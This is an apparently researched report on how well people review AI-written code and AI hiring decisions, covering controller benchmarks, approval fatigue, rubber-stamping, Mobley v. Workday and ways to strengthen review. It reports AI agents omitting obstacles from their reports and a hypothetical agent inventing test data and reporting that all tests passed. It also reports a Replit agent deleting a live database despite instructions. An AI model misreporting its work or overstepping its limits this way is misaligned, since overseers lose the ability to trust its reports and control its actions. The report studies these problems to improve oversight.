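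When the sensor's wire breaks, the current drops to 0 milliamps, which the first line converts to −1.25 metres. That impossible number is the only sign of the fault, and the second line, which looks like careful programming, removes it. The program then treats the tank as empty and keeps the pump running until the tank overflows.

The request never mentioned a broken wire, so no line of the program contradicts it. In Khojah's experiment, 14 of the 32 reviewers used the prompt that supposedly produced the code to help them review it, and some treated the prompt as a requirement to check the code against. Checking this program against its request would lead a reviewer to approve it. The agent's own tests wouldn't help if they came from the same request. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written software, concludes that AI-written tests, even those that run and pass, detect faults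 less well than tests written by people.

A person could have made the same mistake. Seemann (2026), in *Releasing AI-generated software*, points out that reading code was never foolproof and the most common testing mistake is failing to think of a test. But an engineer who programs pumps has probably dealt with a broken wire, and a colleague can ask what the second line is for. Tidy code is weaker evidence that anyone considered how the equipment fails when an AI wrote it. The reviewer has to think to ask how the equipment could fail, without any cue in the code.

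### Controller programs in simulated plants

Researchers have tested how well language models write programs for programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the industrial computers that run equipment such as pumps and conveyors. A PLC reads its sensors, runs its program and updates its outputs in a short, repeating cycle.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, gave eight models 301 programming tasks and compared the results with reference programs after every cycle. Across several methods of generating code, 84% of the programs compiled, meaning software could turn them into code a controller can run, but only 72% behaved correctly. When the models wrote the code directly, 87% of programs were correct if the reference program had 20 lines or fewer, but only 49% were correct if it had more than 80.

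Some of the errors disappeared before the test ended, so checking only the final outputs would have missed 98 of the 157 faulty programs in a sample. For example, a real controller might briefly open a valve at the wrong time, and an engineer who looked only at the end of a simulation would see nothing wrong.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (*PLCWorld*, 2026) connected AI-written programs to a simulated plant, where equipment responded to commands and sensors reported the result. In one example, the program tells a gripper to close, waits for a fixed time and then raises the lift. If the gripper closes too slowly, the lift goes up without the object. The commands are in the right order, so to see the problem a reviewer would have to know how long the gripper can take to close.

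OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 84% of the easy cases but only 25% of the hard ones, in which separate jobs had to share equipment. Programs could also finish a job while breaking a safety rule. When GPT-5.5's programs passed a basic check of their format and connections, 37% of cases still ended in failure or a safety violation. That check was much less demanding than the testing a utility should do, and newer models may do better.

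Kim and colleagues also tested systems in which AI both writes the program and verifies it. In one case, the program had to pass an object to a receiver. It waited for confirmation that the receiver had the object before letting go, but the receiver couldn't confirm this until the program let go, so it never did. The program passed its checks because the AI had made the same wrong assumption in both the program and the checks. A human reviewer who relied on those checks would have had no warning of the fault.

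These experiments show how often AI-written controller programs are faulty, but not how many of the faults a control engineer would catch. The evaluation of an earlier system, LLM4PLC, comes slightly closer to measuring this. According to *Domain Specific Benchmarks for Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), LLM4PLC used compilers and other automatic checkers to raise the share of programs that passed from 47% to 72%, and experts rated the quality of its code. But an expert can rate a program highly and still miss a fault in it.

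Without such a study, it is hard to know whether control engineers would do better or worse than the Python programmers who fixed 39% of hidden defects. Control engineers know the equipment and may be quick to think of a broken wire or a slow gripper, but they must also keep track of timing and physical conditions that don't appear in the code.

### What the agent doesn't mention

Reviewers usually start with the agent's own account of what it did. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that in two of its tests, its new models more often failed to mention obstacles to their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent.

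Suppose the utility asks an agent to test the new pump program on last winter's sensor records. The file is missing, so the agent invents some readings, runs the tests and reports that they all passed. The report is accurate but omits the invented readings, so the reviewer will assume that the program has coped with a real winter, including the week when ice damaged a sensor wire. OpenAI's tests measured what the models left out, not whether people then missed more faults. They probably would, because they have little reason to test for a risk they believe has already been tested.

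Agents also make choices without pointing them out. According to *SWE-chat*, agents such as Claude Code ask a clarifying question in only 3% of turns, though often there is nothing to clarify. If a request doesn't say what the code should do when a signal is lost, the agent will probably choose a behaviour without asking, and the reviewer may not realise there was a choice to make.

More explanation doesn't necessarily help reviewers find faults. In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, explanations in plain English didn't help programmers judge assertions overall. Kemper (2025), in *When the Vibes Are Off*, warns that agents can write documentation and risk assessments that look plausible but misdescribe the software. She argues that only manual review can make software secure. The experiments described here support her warning about such documents more than her confidence in manual review.

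Telling reviewers what has not been tested would probably help more. One of Dissanayake's participants caught a defect after noticing that the supplied example didn't cover a particular requirement. Similarly, the note "not tested with a disconnected sensor" would give the pump's reviewer a specific case to check first.

### Surveys of engineering leaders

*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports on a July and August 2026 survey of 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies that develop mission-critical software. Of these leaders, 81% said their organisation had had an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. The survey also found that 35% of AI-generated code went into live use before engineers fully understood it.

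The research firm Coleman Parkes ran the survey for Undo, according to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026). Undo sells debugging tools, so it benefits if companies worry about code they don't understand. The answers may still be accurate, but they are managers' opinions and estimates, not records of what happened.

The 81% figure is also a poor measure of how risky each change is. Suppose a company releases 1,000 AI-written changes in six months, and each has a one in 600 chance of causing an incident. The chance of at least one incident is 1 − (599/600)^1000, or about 81%. Without a figure for human-written changes, nobody can tell whether AI has made incidents more likely. The survey also doesn't show whether anyone had reviewed the changes that caused incidents, or whether a more careful reviewer would have prevented the incidents.

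The 35% figure is more relevant to review, but "fully understood" is a demanding standard that managers will interpret differently. Many companies also run old human-written code that no current employee fully understands. Engineers who use agents share some of the concern. In *Hedwig* (2026), 13 of 21 experienced users named subtle bugs that pass review as a leading worry, though a survey of worries can't measure how many such bugs there are.

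## Why does review become a formality at work?

An employer can pick a competent recruiter, give them full authority to override the hiring tool and still get rubber-stamping. The employer also decides how many applications the recruiter receives, how much time they have and what earns them praise. Experiments on individual reviewers mostly leave out workplace pressures such as having 2,000 applications to finish by Friday, or a manager asking why a change to a pump program has not gone live yet.

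### More than anyone can read

Reading 2,000 applications at three minutes each takes 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks. If the shortlist is due in a week and the recruiter has only 20 hours for it, they can spend 36 seconds on each application, or read 400 properly and rely on the score for the rest. Either way, the employer's records may look the same as if the recruiter had spent the full 100 hours.

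The same arithmetic applies to code. Suppose six engineers at a water utility each spend two hours a day reviewing code. At 200 lines an hour, roughly the speed at which the careful readers in the previous section found 68% of defects, they can review 2,400 lines a day. That was enough when the team wrote 2,000 lines a day by hand. Now its AI agents write 6,000, which would take 30 hours a day to review, or five hours per engineer. If nothing changes, the backlog of unreviewed code grows by 3,600 lines a day. After ten working days it reaches 36,000 lines, which would take the team another 15 days to clear even if the agents stopped.

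A long review queue does little harm to safety if the deadline can move, but if the deadline is fixed, code that is still unread has to be deployed. The table uses assumed values of five faults per 1,000 lines and a 68% detection rate for code that somebody reads carefully.

| What the team does with a day's 6,000 lines | Faults that go live |
|---|---|
| Releases only the 2,400 lines it has read | About 4 |
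| Reads all 6,000 carefully, at five hours per engineer | About 10 |
| Reads 2,400 carefully and approves the rest unread | About 22 |
| Approves everything unread | 30 |

Skimming all 6,000 lines in the usual 12 hours would probably give a result somewhere between the second and last rows. In the third row, the engineers are as skilled and conscientious as before, and they review the same amount of code just as well. Yet 22 faults go live, compared with about three when they wrote the code themselves.

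Some evidence suggests that real teams face this problem. Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, analysed data from more than 10,000 developers for *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025). Teams that used AI heavily completed 98% more code changes than other teams, but their reviews took 91% longer. Much of the extra time may have been spent waiting, and the comparison doesn't establish that AI caused it.

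A case from American health insurance suggests how little time a required review can take. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that over two months, doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims flagged by software, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. At that speed, a recruiter could get through all 2,000 applications in 40 minutes.

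### Approval fatigue

Coding agents often ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. An engineer at the utility might get 80 such requests in an afternoon. Most are harmless, such as a request to list files, but one would send new settings to a live pump controller. All 80 appear in the same small box with an "approve" button, and by the fiftieth the engineer may have stopped reading, a problem called approval fatigue. Unlike automation bias, which comes from relying too much on the machine, approval fatigue comes from the number of requests, so it can affect even an engineer who distrusts the agent.

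Hospitals had a similar problem long before coding agents existed. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed research on software that warns doctors about risky prescriptions. Doctors dismissed 49% to 96% of the warnings. Many dismissals were sensible, because the software often warned about risks that didn't matter for the patient. But each irrelevant warning gives doctors more reason to expect the next one to be irrelevant.

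When few requests are harmful, a manager can hardly tell a careful reviewer from a careless one by approval rate. If one request in 200 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.5% of requests, and someone who approves everything without reading it approves 100%. Over 1,000 requests, they differ by five decisions. A high approval rate therefore doesn't prove that a reviewer is careless, and a manager may mistake a log of 1,000 approvals for diligence.

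The engineer can often tell the agent to stop asking about a type of command. This is reasonable for listing files, but people tend to do it when they are already annoyed, and may well allow too much. An organisation whose agents must ask about everything can therefore end up with less control than one whose agents must ask only about commands that could do damage.

### When careful review costs the reviewer

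Employers commonly measure recruiters by how quickly they fill vacancies, and software teams by whether they release on time. Nobody counts the good applicants whom the AI scored low and the recruiter overlooked. A recruiter who spends another week reading low-scoring applications will therefore look worse by the employer's measure, however many good people they find.

In code, people also notice a delay sooner than a mistake. Suppose the second engineer has a vague doubt about the new pump program and puts the chance of a serious fault at 2%. A flood would cost £500,000, so approving the program without checking it has an expected cost of £10,000. Checking it properly would delay the release by a day and cost the utility £1,000, so the utility should clearly want the engineer to check. But the engineer will have to explain the delay tomorrow, whereas there is a 98% chance that nobody will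 ever ask about the approval.

In another ProPublica report on Cigna, from 2024, Debby Day, a doctor who had reviewed cases for the company, said her managers tracked how fast doctors worked and threatened to fire her for being too slow. She had been checking nurses' recommendations and sometimes found mistakes. Cigna replied that its doctors were not allowed to rubber-stamp a nurse's recommendation. Even with that rule, speed targets could make rubber-stamping the easiest way to keep the job. Day's account alone can't show how common such pressure is, and she was reviewing people's work, not an AI's. But a recruiter with a similar target would have the same reason to agree with an AI's score.

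### Losing the skill to review

Reviewers may also get worse at a task once AI does most of it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies performed without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma 28.4% of the time before the clinics introduced it and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The study did not randomize patients, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain some of the drop.

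Engineers who rely on AI while learning may never acquire the skill to review code. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 software developers to complete a task with a programming library they didn't know. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz about the library afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, which is most of what a reviewer does. The quiz came soon after a single short task, so the experiment can't show what happens over years of work.

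Employers influence how skilled their reviewers are through whom they hire and what work they assign. Today's reviewers mostly learned by writing programs or reading applications themselves. A utility that gives all its routine programming to agents sees the savings immediately and may have excellent reviewers for ten years, then find when its senior engineers retire that their replacements have never programmed a pump. Similarly, a recruiter who has only seen shortlists will have no experience of spotting a good applicant whose CV looks unpromising.

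### Applicants the reviewer never sees

Hiring software often shows recruiters only the applicants with the highest scores, so recruiters can't check the rest even if they have time. They can review the shortlist carefully and still miss most of the tool's errors. Suppose a tool wrongly rejects 90 applicants and wrongly puts 20 on the shortlist. A recruiter who sees only the shortlist and removes 18 of those 20 appears to have a detection rate of 90%, but the rate across all 110 errors is about 16%. The 90 applicants who were wrongly rejected stay rejected.

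Many employers know that their filters lose good people. *Hidden Workers* (2021), by Fuller, Raman and colleagues, surveyed more than 2,250 executives in the United States, Britain and Germany. Eighty-eight percent agreed that their hiring process screened out qualified candidates for highly skilled jobs because they didn't match the exact criteria in the job description. Nearly half of the companies filtered out people with an employment gap of more than six months. These are executives' impressions, not counts of rejected applicants, but executives have little reason to exaggerate their own companies' mistakes.

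Code review software can also hide changes. It often collapses very long or machine-generated files, and the reviewer has to click to open them. This is convenient when a file is routine, but an agent may have put the only important change there.

### What Mobley v. Workday has and hasn't settled

The American lawsuit *Mobley v. Workday* is partly about whether employers ever considered the people their software ranked. Derek Mobley, who is Black and over 40 and has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software and got none. According to *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening* (Hale, 2026), he alleges that the software blocked him before the employers could consider him. In his complaint, he describes one rejection that arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

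A rejection at that hour suggests that software sent it, but an AI may not have made the decision. The employer may have used a fixed question, such as whether the applicant has a certain licence, or a recruiter in another time zone may have sent the rejection. A slow rejection wouldn't prove that a person reviewed the application either, because software can delay an email for a week. As in the Uber cases, the court would need records of what any reviewer did.

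Judge Rita Lin has not yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone, or whether it rejected people without human review. In 2024 she let the case go ahead on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. At that stage, a judge asks only whether the allegations would break the law if true. On 22 June 2026 she mostly refused to dismiss claims the plaintiffs had added since. According to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), she held that California's discrimination law could cover applicants elsewhere, because Workday allegedly acted from its headquarters in the state. She also let the plaintiffs argue that the software screens out disabled people through indirect signs such as employment gaps. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the right procedure.

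Workday says the claims are false. In a statement quoted by Claims Journal, a spokesperson said the company's tools don't make hiring decisions "in California or anywhere else" and look only at qualifications. In two court filings on 10 November, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that recruiters and managers at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court could judge its role only job by job. More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim, and Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored the overwhelming majority of them.

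Workday also says that the plaintiffs, in their own statements, reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and at nearly 500 that had not. This would weaken any argument that a rejection is itself a sign of AI screening. It is much weaker evidence that the features had no effect, because most applicants for most jobs are rejected or get no answer anyway. It would be more useful to compare how often similar people got interviews with the features on and off.

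By September the plaintiffs were asking to bring a class action, as Dayton's BIN 1340 reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Lin will hear arguments on 9 March 2027. Workday's defence relies on the employers' recruiters having made real decisions. That defence would be much weaker if the recruiters saw only the top 100 of 2,000 applicants, or approved 1,900 rejections in an hour.

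### Failures without review, and failures despite checks

Sometimes AI damages a live system without anyone having reviewed its action first. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from the company Replit. He said the agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to make no more changes without permission. Replit said it would separate test databases from live ones. The incident shows that telling an agent to wait for approval is no substitute for software that blocks the command until a person approves it. Because Lemkin never saw the command before it ran, the incident provides no evidence about how well people review.

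At least one of two failures in November 2026 happened despite extensive checks. On 12 November, Microsoft's email service Exchange Online stopped working, along with parts of Teams and other products. The outage affected more than 70 countries. *Massive Microsoft outage disrupts businesses, government agencies worldwide* (Deutscher, 2026) describes delayed court cases in the United States and a warning from British pharmacists that prescriptions might take longer.

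Microsoft traced the failure to a July update to its gateway servers, which pass traffic to its online services. The update had passed its load tests, which check how software copes with heavy traffic, and had run worldwide for more than three months. But it contained a defect that could make parts of a server's software wait for one another until the machine ran out of processing power and memory. Constantin (2026) explains in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* that the problem was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, while the tests had focused on weaker ones.

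Two ordinary events then exposed the defect. An unrelated problem had taken nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity out of service, so each remaining server had to carry about 16% more traffic. Teams also switched to the same gateway about 15 hours before the outage. At the midday peak, servers began to fail, and each failure sent more traffic to the others. In less than two hours, more than 80% had stopped responding. If traffic had stayed the same, each server still working would have faced over five times its normal share.

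Several of the safeguards that a careful utility would use for its pump program failed in this outage. A staged rollout didn't help, because the defect had no effect until the load changed. The usual rollback didn't help either. According to Spiker (2026), in *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage*, Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna said the company couldn't quickly reverse a change that was several months old. Engineers had to write a new update and restart the servers in groups. By November, anyone asked whether the July update was safe would have pointed to the tests it had passed and three months without trouble.

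Lamanna's explanation is about testing, and Spiker reports nothing from him about code review. If engineers did read the update before its release, they missed the defect too, though it would have been hard to spot by reading the code. The outage shows that conventional checks at a large, experienced company can miss a serious fault, but we can't tell from it what share of faults they catch, because nobody outside Microsoft knows how many others the same checks caught.

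The outage also provides no evidence about AI-written code. On 13 November Microsoft said the problem was "not related to cyber or AI / agents", according to Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365*. The company told customers about the July defect two days later, so its earlier statement doesn't settle whether anyone used AI to help write the update. Even if someone did, one outage couldn't show that AI-written code fails more often.

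The day after Microsoft's outage began, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped all departures in the United States for nearly five hours. Excess data traffic had disrupted radar feeds and radio communications at 17 of its 22 main control centres for en-route flights. According to Halldale Group's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026), the excess traffic came from a site in Texas and another in Arkansas, and a contractor, L3Harris, had been installing a new router at the Arkansas site. The network stabilised once L3Harris blocked both sites. All of the roughly 3,500 aircraft in the air landed safely, but airlines cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, some of them for other reasons. *FAA halting installation of new routers after communications failure* (Richardson, 2026) puts the total at nearly 20,000.

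*Legacy tech issue led to FAA's nationwide ground stop* (Konkel, 2026) reports that officials saw no connection between the ground stop and the Microsoft outage. Sources told CBS News that a network update had caused a reboot and a crash (*FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights*, 2026). In its statement, the FAA didn't mention AI or describe any review of the installation, and it was still looking for the root cause. Nobody has shown that a reviewer had the chance to find a fault, so it would be wrong to count this as a case of a reviewer missing one.

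The FAA's experience is still a warning about staged rollouts. The equipment was installed at only one remote site, but that site shared a network with control centres across the country. A utility that tries a new program at one pumping station should first check what else that station can disrupt.

### The moral crumple zone

After a failure, investigators usually look for the person who approved the change. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Elish argues that a person working with an automated system can end up protecting the system and the company behind it by taking blame the person doesn't deserve. She compares this to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

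One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators thought it was shut because of a light on the control panel, but the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. They then made the accident worse by cutting back the emergency water supply. Many early accounts blamed the operators, though they had acted on what a badly designed panel showed them.

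A recruiter with 36 seconds per application is in a similar position. If a rejected applicant complains, the employer can say that a trained person with full authority made the decision, which is true but incomplete. Under laws such as Illinois's, the employer remains liable for discrimination, so the recruiter is unlikely to pay damages. The recruiter may instead get a warning or another training course, while the tool, the deadline and the 2,000 applications stay the same.

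An engineer who approves code is more exposed to blame, because the approval includes their name and the time. If a street floods, the record might show that the second engineer approved the pump program at 4:52 on a Friday afternoon. It would probably not show that the agents had written another 6,000 lines that day, or that the agent hadn't mentioned that test data was missing.

Some reviewers do deserve blame. An engineer who had a free morning and clear requirements but approved the program without opening it could have prevented the flood. A fair investigator would ask whether another competent engineer with the same time and information would have found the fault. If most would have missed it, as most of the programmers in Dissanayake's experiment missed hidden defects, disciplining one person won't make the next flood less likely. It may also lead colleagues who expect to be blamed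 for any fault to reject every unfamiliar change, which would make the queue of unread code grow even faster.

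## What makes review work better, and what can take its place?

Disciplining an engineer for approving a faulty pump program does not give the next reviewer more time or better information. An organisation that wants fewer faults can change how reviewers work, choose more carefully what they review, or rely more on other checks. Researchers have tested only some of these remedies, and the effects on experienced professionals are often small.

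### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A recruiter who sees a score of 58 before opening a CV may well look through it for reasons it scored badly. This is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure or answer one sees. An employer can try to prevent it by hiding the score until the recruiter has recorded a judgement.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which people judged defendants' guilt from witness statements with help from a supposed AI. In the first, 150 people from Spain each judged three cases, and the AI gave the wrong answer in the third. Across the experiments, wrong answers made people less accurate, particularly when they saw the AI's answer before judging. The participants weren't legal professionals, though, and the cases were simulated.

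The benefit of judging first looks smaller among experts. *Who Goes First?* (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in X-rays. Eight recorded a diagnosis before seeing the AI's flags, and the other 11 saw them from the start. On findings where radiologists rarely disagree, those who judged first were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the others. When the AI was right, they did slightly worse, at 94% compared with 96%. If these figures are accurate, judging first raises overall accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. But with so few people, the differences could easily be due to chance.

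Judging first didn't take the radiologists any longer. But they changed their minds on only 5% of the findings where they had disagreed with the AI, so they ignored good advice along with bad. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), by contrast, pathology experts who had already made their own estimates moved about halfway towards the AI's figure on average, and further under time pressure. An expert who had estimated 30% might settle on 40% after the AI suggested 50%. Recording a judgement first doesn't guarantee that people will stick to it, or that they will change it when they should.

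Before opening the agent's code for a pump, a second engineer could spend five minutes listing how the pump might fail. An engineer who listed a broken sensor wire would then have a reason to test for one. None of these experiments tested this approach.

### Reasons, rewards and evidence

Some agencies require a written reason and a supervisor's approval for every override. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) lists such rules among the measures researchers still need to evaluate. Written reasons would be useful in a dispute like Uber's, but requiring them only for overrides makes approval the easier choice. An employer could instead ask for a one-sentence explanation in a random tenth of cases, whatever the recruiter decided. At a minute each, explaining all 1,000 decisions would take nearly 17 hours, and explaining a tenth would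 take less than two.

Rewarding accuracy may also help. In experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people could decline to answer. With no money at stake, they declined about 35% of the time without AI advice but only 1% of the time with it. Paying for correct answers raised the rate with advice to 7%. It also made people more likely to override the advice, which improved their accuracy. An employer could give recruiters an "unsure" button that passes an application to a colleague, and judge recruiters by accuracy instead of speed. To measure accuracy, the employer would need some cases where it knew the right answer.

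Explaining the AI's answer has been less successful. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people predicted incomes and reoffending with an AI's help, and some also saw analyses written by a language model. The analyses didn't significantly change how accurate people were or how often they followed wrong advice. In another experiment, described in an article in The Parliament Magazine, people didn't learn to ignore poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

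Those experiments added explanations to a recommendation. A tool could instead show only evidence, for instance by highlighting the forklift licence on a CV without giving a score. Green thinks this kind of support is promising but needs testing. The recruiter would have to weigh the evidence, which takes longer, and would still be misled if the tool failed to highlight something important.

Splitting a large code change into smaller ones didn't help developers find more defects in the experiment described earlier, but it does let a utility accept the new water level while rejecting the agent's rewrite of the sensor code. But some faults only appear when two changes are combined. For example, one change might start storing the level in centimetres while another, which a different engineer reviews, still treats it as metres. An easier step is to put the riskiest file first, since reviewers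 tend to miss more defects in the files they see last.

### Choosing which decisions to review

A recruiter who can read only 50 of 1,000 decisions needs a way to choose which ones. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, Barach (2026) proposes using software to find the decisions that bias influenced most. The software scores an applicant, replaces the details that reveal sex, race or age with those of an advantaged group, and scores the applicant again. The bigger the difference between the two scores, the sooner a person should review the decision.

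When Barach ranked decisions this way, the top 5% contained 55% of the applicants harmed by bias. A random 5% contained only 6% of them, as did a selection based on applicants' group membership.

The experiment mainly used Adult, a standard set of US census records, along with COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending. It involved no recruiters or job applicants. Barach trained a model on the census data to predict who earned more than $50,000, and treated a prediction of high income as passing a hiring screen. The model received people's sex and race directly, whereas many hiring tools would have to infer them from indirect signs, which are harder to find and replace.

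The other results make the 55% less impressive. Half of the harmed applicants were in the top 1% of decisions, and reviewing the next 4% found few more. Finding 80% of the harmed applicants required reviewing 34% of all decisions, and finding 90% required reviewing 54%.

Barach counts applicants as harmed if the model rejected them but would have passed them with the advantaged group's details. The software could find them more simply by comparing the two scores it has already calculated. Only 0.9% of the 14,653 test decisions were harmful in this sense, so it could list all 130 or so for a person to read. The ranking misses many of them because it ignores how close each applicant was to the cut-off.

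Replacing the details changed 8% of the outcomes, but only 0.9% were rejections that became passes. The rest must have been passes that became rejections, which is hard to explain if the new details really belonged to an advantaged group. Even when Barach corrected every changed outcome, women were only 0.45 times as likely to pass as men, up from 0.08. Part of the gap remained because the model also relied on education and working hours, which differ between the groups.

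Targeted review is still sensible, but it finds only the kind of fault that the ranking is designed to detect. A tool that misreads two-column CVs may harm men and women equally, and targeted review wouldn't reveal that. An employer with time to read 60 of its 900 rejections could read 40 from the top of the ranking and 20 chosen at random. The random sample might reveal a problem the employer hadn't thought of. Similarly, a utility could have engineers read every change that affects sensors, alarms or shutdowns, and a random sample of the others. In hiring, the rejections that nobody reads would still count as solely automated under European and British law.

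### Testing reviewers with known errors

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes that organisations routinely test whether their staff recognise mistakes in AI advice.

Suppose an employer prepares 200 fictitious applications and has several experienced people agree on the right result for each. The tool's recommendation is wrong for 40 of them and right for 160. The employer slips the applications into a recruiter's queue over a few weeks. The recruiter overrides 26 of the 40 wrong recommendations and 12 of the 160 right ones.

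- The estimated detection rate is 26/40, or 65%.
- The estimated false override rate is 12/160, or 7.5%.

These estimates are rough because there were so few test cases. The recruiter's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 78%, and the false override rate from 4% to 13%. Under the error formula given earlier, a recruiter with exactly the estimated rates would reduce the number of errors only if the tool was wrong more than about 10% of the time.

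The test also makes the recruiter's ordinary override rate more informative. If *r* is the share of real recommendations that the recruiter overrides, the tool's error rate is roughly

*p* = (*r* − *f*)/(*d* − *f*)

where *d* is the detection rate and *f* the false override rate. If the recruiter overrides 13% of real recommendations, the tool is probably wrong about (13 − 7.5)/(65 − 7.5), or 10%, of the time. This assumes that the recruiter does about as well on real applications as on the fictitious ones.

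Without such a test, an override rate says very little. Suppose a tool gets 100 of 1,000 applications wrong, and two recruiters each override 80 of its recommendations:

| | Recruiter A | Recruiter B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden, out of 100 | 70 | 8 |
| Right recommendations overridden, out of 900 | 10 | 72 |
| Override rate | 8% | 8% |
| Errors left after review | 40 | 164 |

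Recruiter A removes most of the tool's errors. Recruiter B does no better than overriding at random, and leaves 64 more errors than there would be with no review. A manager who saw only the override rates couldn't tell the two recruiters apart.

An AI that renews prescriptions in Utah illustrates this problem. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, doctors working for the company Doctronic agreed with 91% of the renewals its AI recommended in the first five months. In the other cases they asked for more information, but a second doctor usually thought this was unnecessary. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two doctors considered the renewal appropriate. The 9% disagreement rate may therefore exaggerate the AI's errors, and the 91% agreement rate doesn't show that the doctors would have caught a dangerous renewal.

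A very low override rate can be just as ambiguous. Agudo and colleagues cite reports that officials in Catalonia disagreed with RisCanvi, a tool that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, 3.2% of the time. Only 18% of the prisoners it rated high-risk reoffended. Together, these figures are a reason to suspect rubber-stamping, but a prisoner can be a real risk and still not reoffend, so they don't show how many ratings the officials should have changed.

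Someone has to write convincing planted errors and make sure they never take effect. If a reviewer missed a deliberate fault in a pump program and the utility installed the program, it could cause a flood. Reviewers should know that tests happen, but not when. If managers punish every miss, reviewers may start overriding anything that looks unusual, which would raise the false override rate. Showing reviewers what they missed would be more useful, since the programmers in Dissanayake's experiment found more hidden defects after seeing their results.

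### Reviewing less as evidence builds up

An organisation can review everything at first and then cut back if the tool does well. Utah is trying this with an AI from the company Nolla Health that prescribes acne treatments. It can choose only from preapproved treatments that patients put on their skin, and it doesn't treat severe acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

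1. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves every prescription before the patient receives it.
2. In a stage that covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions by itself, and a doctor reviews them afterwards, every day.
3. After that, a doctor reviews a sample every week.

The pilot is due to end on 5 October 2027. Only its first stage is human review before deployment. In the second stage, a doctor who finds a bad prescription can contact the patient within a day or so, which is probably soon enough for most acne creams. Next-day review could also work for hiring rejections, as long as the job is still open. It would be a poor way to check pump programs, because a street can flood in an afternoon.

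The first 100 patients can reveal common problems but not rare ones. If one patient in 1,000 received a dangerous prescription, the chance of seeing no such case would be 90% among 100 patients and 61% among 500. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in earlier cases, but agreement has the same weakness here as in Doctronic's pilot.

Review in Doctronic's pilot, which began in January 2026, is also supposed to taper. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* says doctors would review the first 250 patients' cases in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, while Fierce Healthcare says 10% of cases will be checked in the second phase. About seven months in, doctors were still reviewing every case.

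In April, Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) pointed out that a doctor was reviewing every refill. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the state declined to suspend the pilot and found that the AI was "operating safely at the standard of care". Once doctors stop reviewing every refill, the state will need evidence about the AI itself to justify the pilot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an early status report, said that nobody had reported a serious safety incident but that there was not yet robust evidence of benefits.

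A taper should also be reversible. If a company updates its model, the earlier cases are weaker evidence of how the new version will behave, so full review should resume for a while. The organisation should decide in advance which errors would also bring back full review. Otherwise it will have to decide just after an error, when it has already moved the reviewers to other work.

### Checks that can replace some review

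Other checks find some faults that reviewers miss, but each has gaps of its own.

| Check | Faults it can find | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Bias audit before use | A tool that passes some groups much less often than others | Which individual decisions were unfair, and mistakes that affect all groups equally |
| Automated tests | Wrong results in the situations somebody thought to test | Wrong results in any other situation, and tests that expect the wrong result |
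| Formal proof | Any violation of a precisely stated rule, in every situation the proof covers | A missing or mistaken rule, and equipment that behaves differently from the proof's assumptions |
| Staged rollout | Faults that appear under real conditions during the trial | Faults that need rare conditions or a larger scale |
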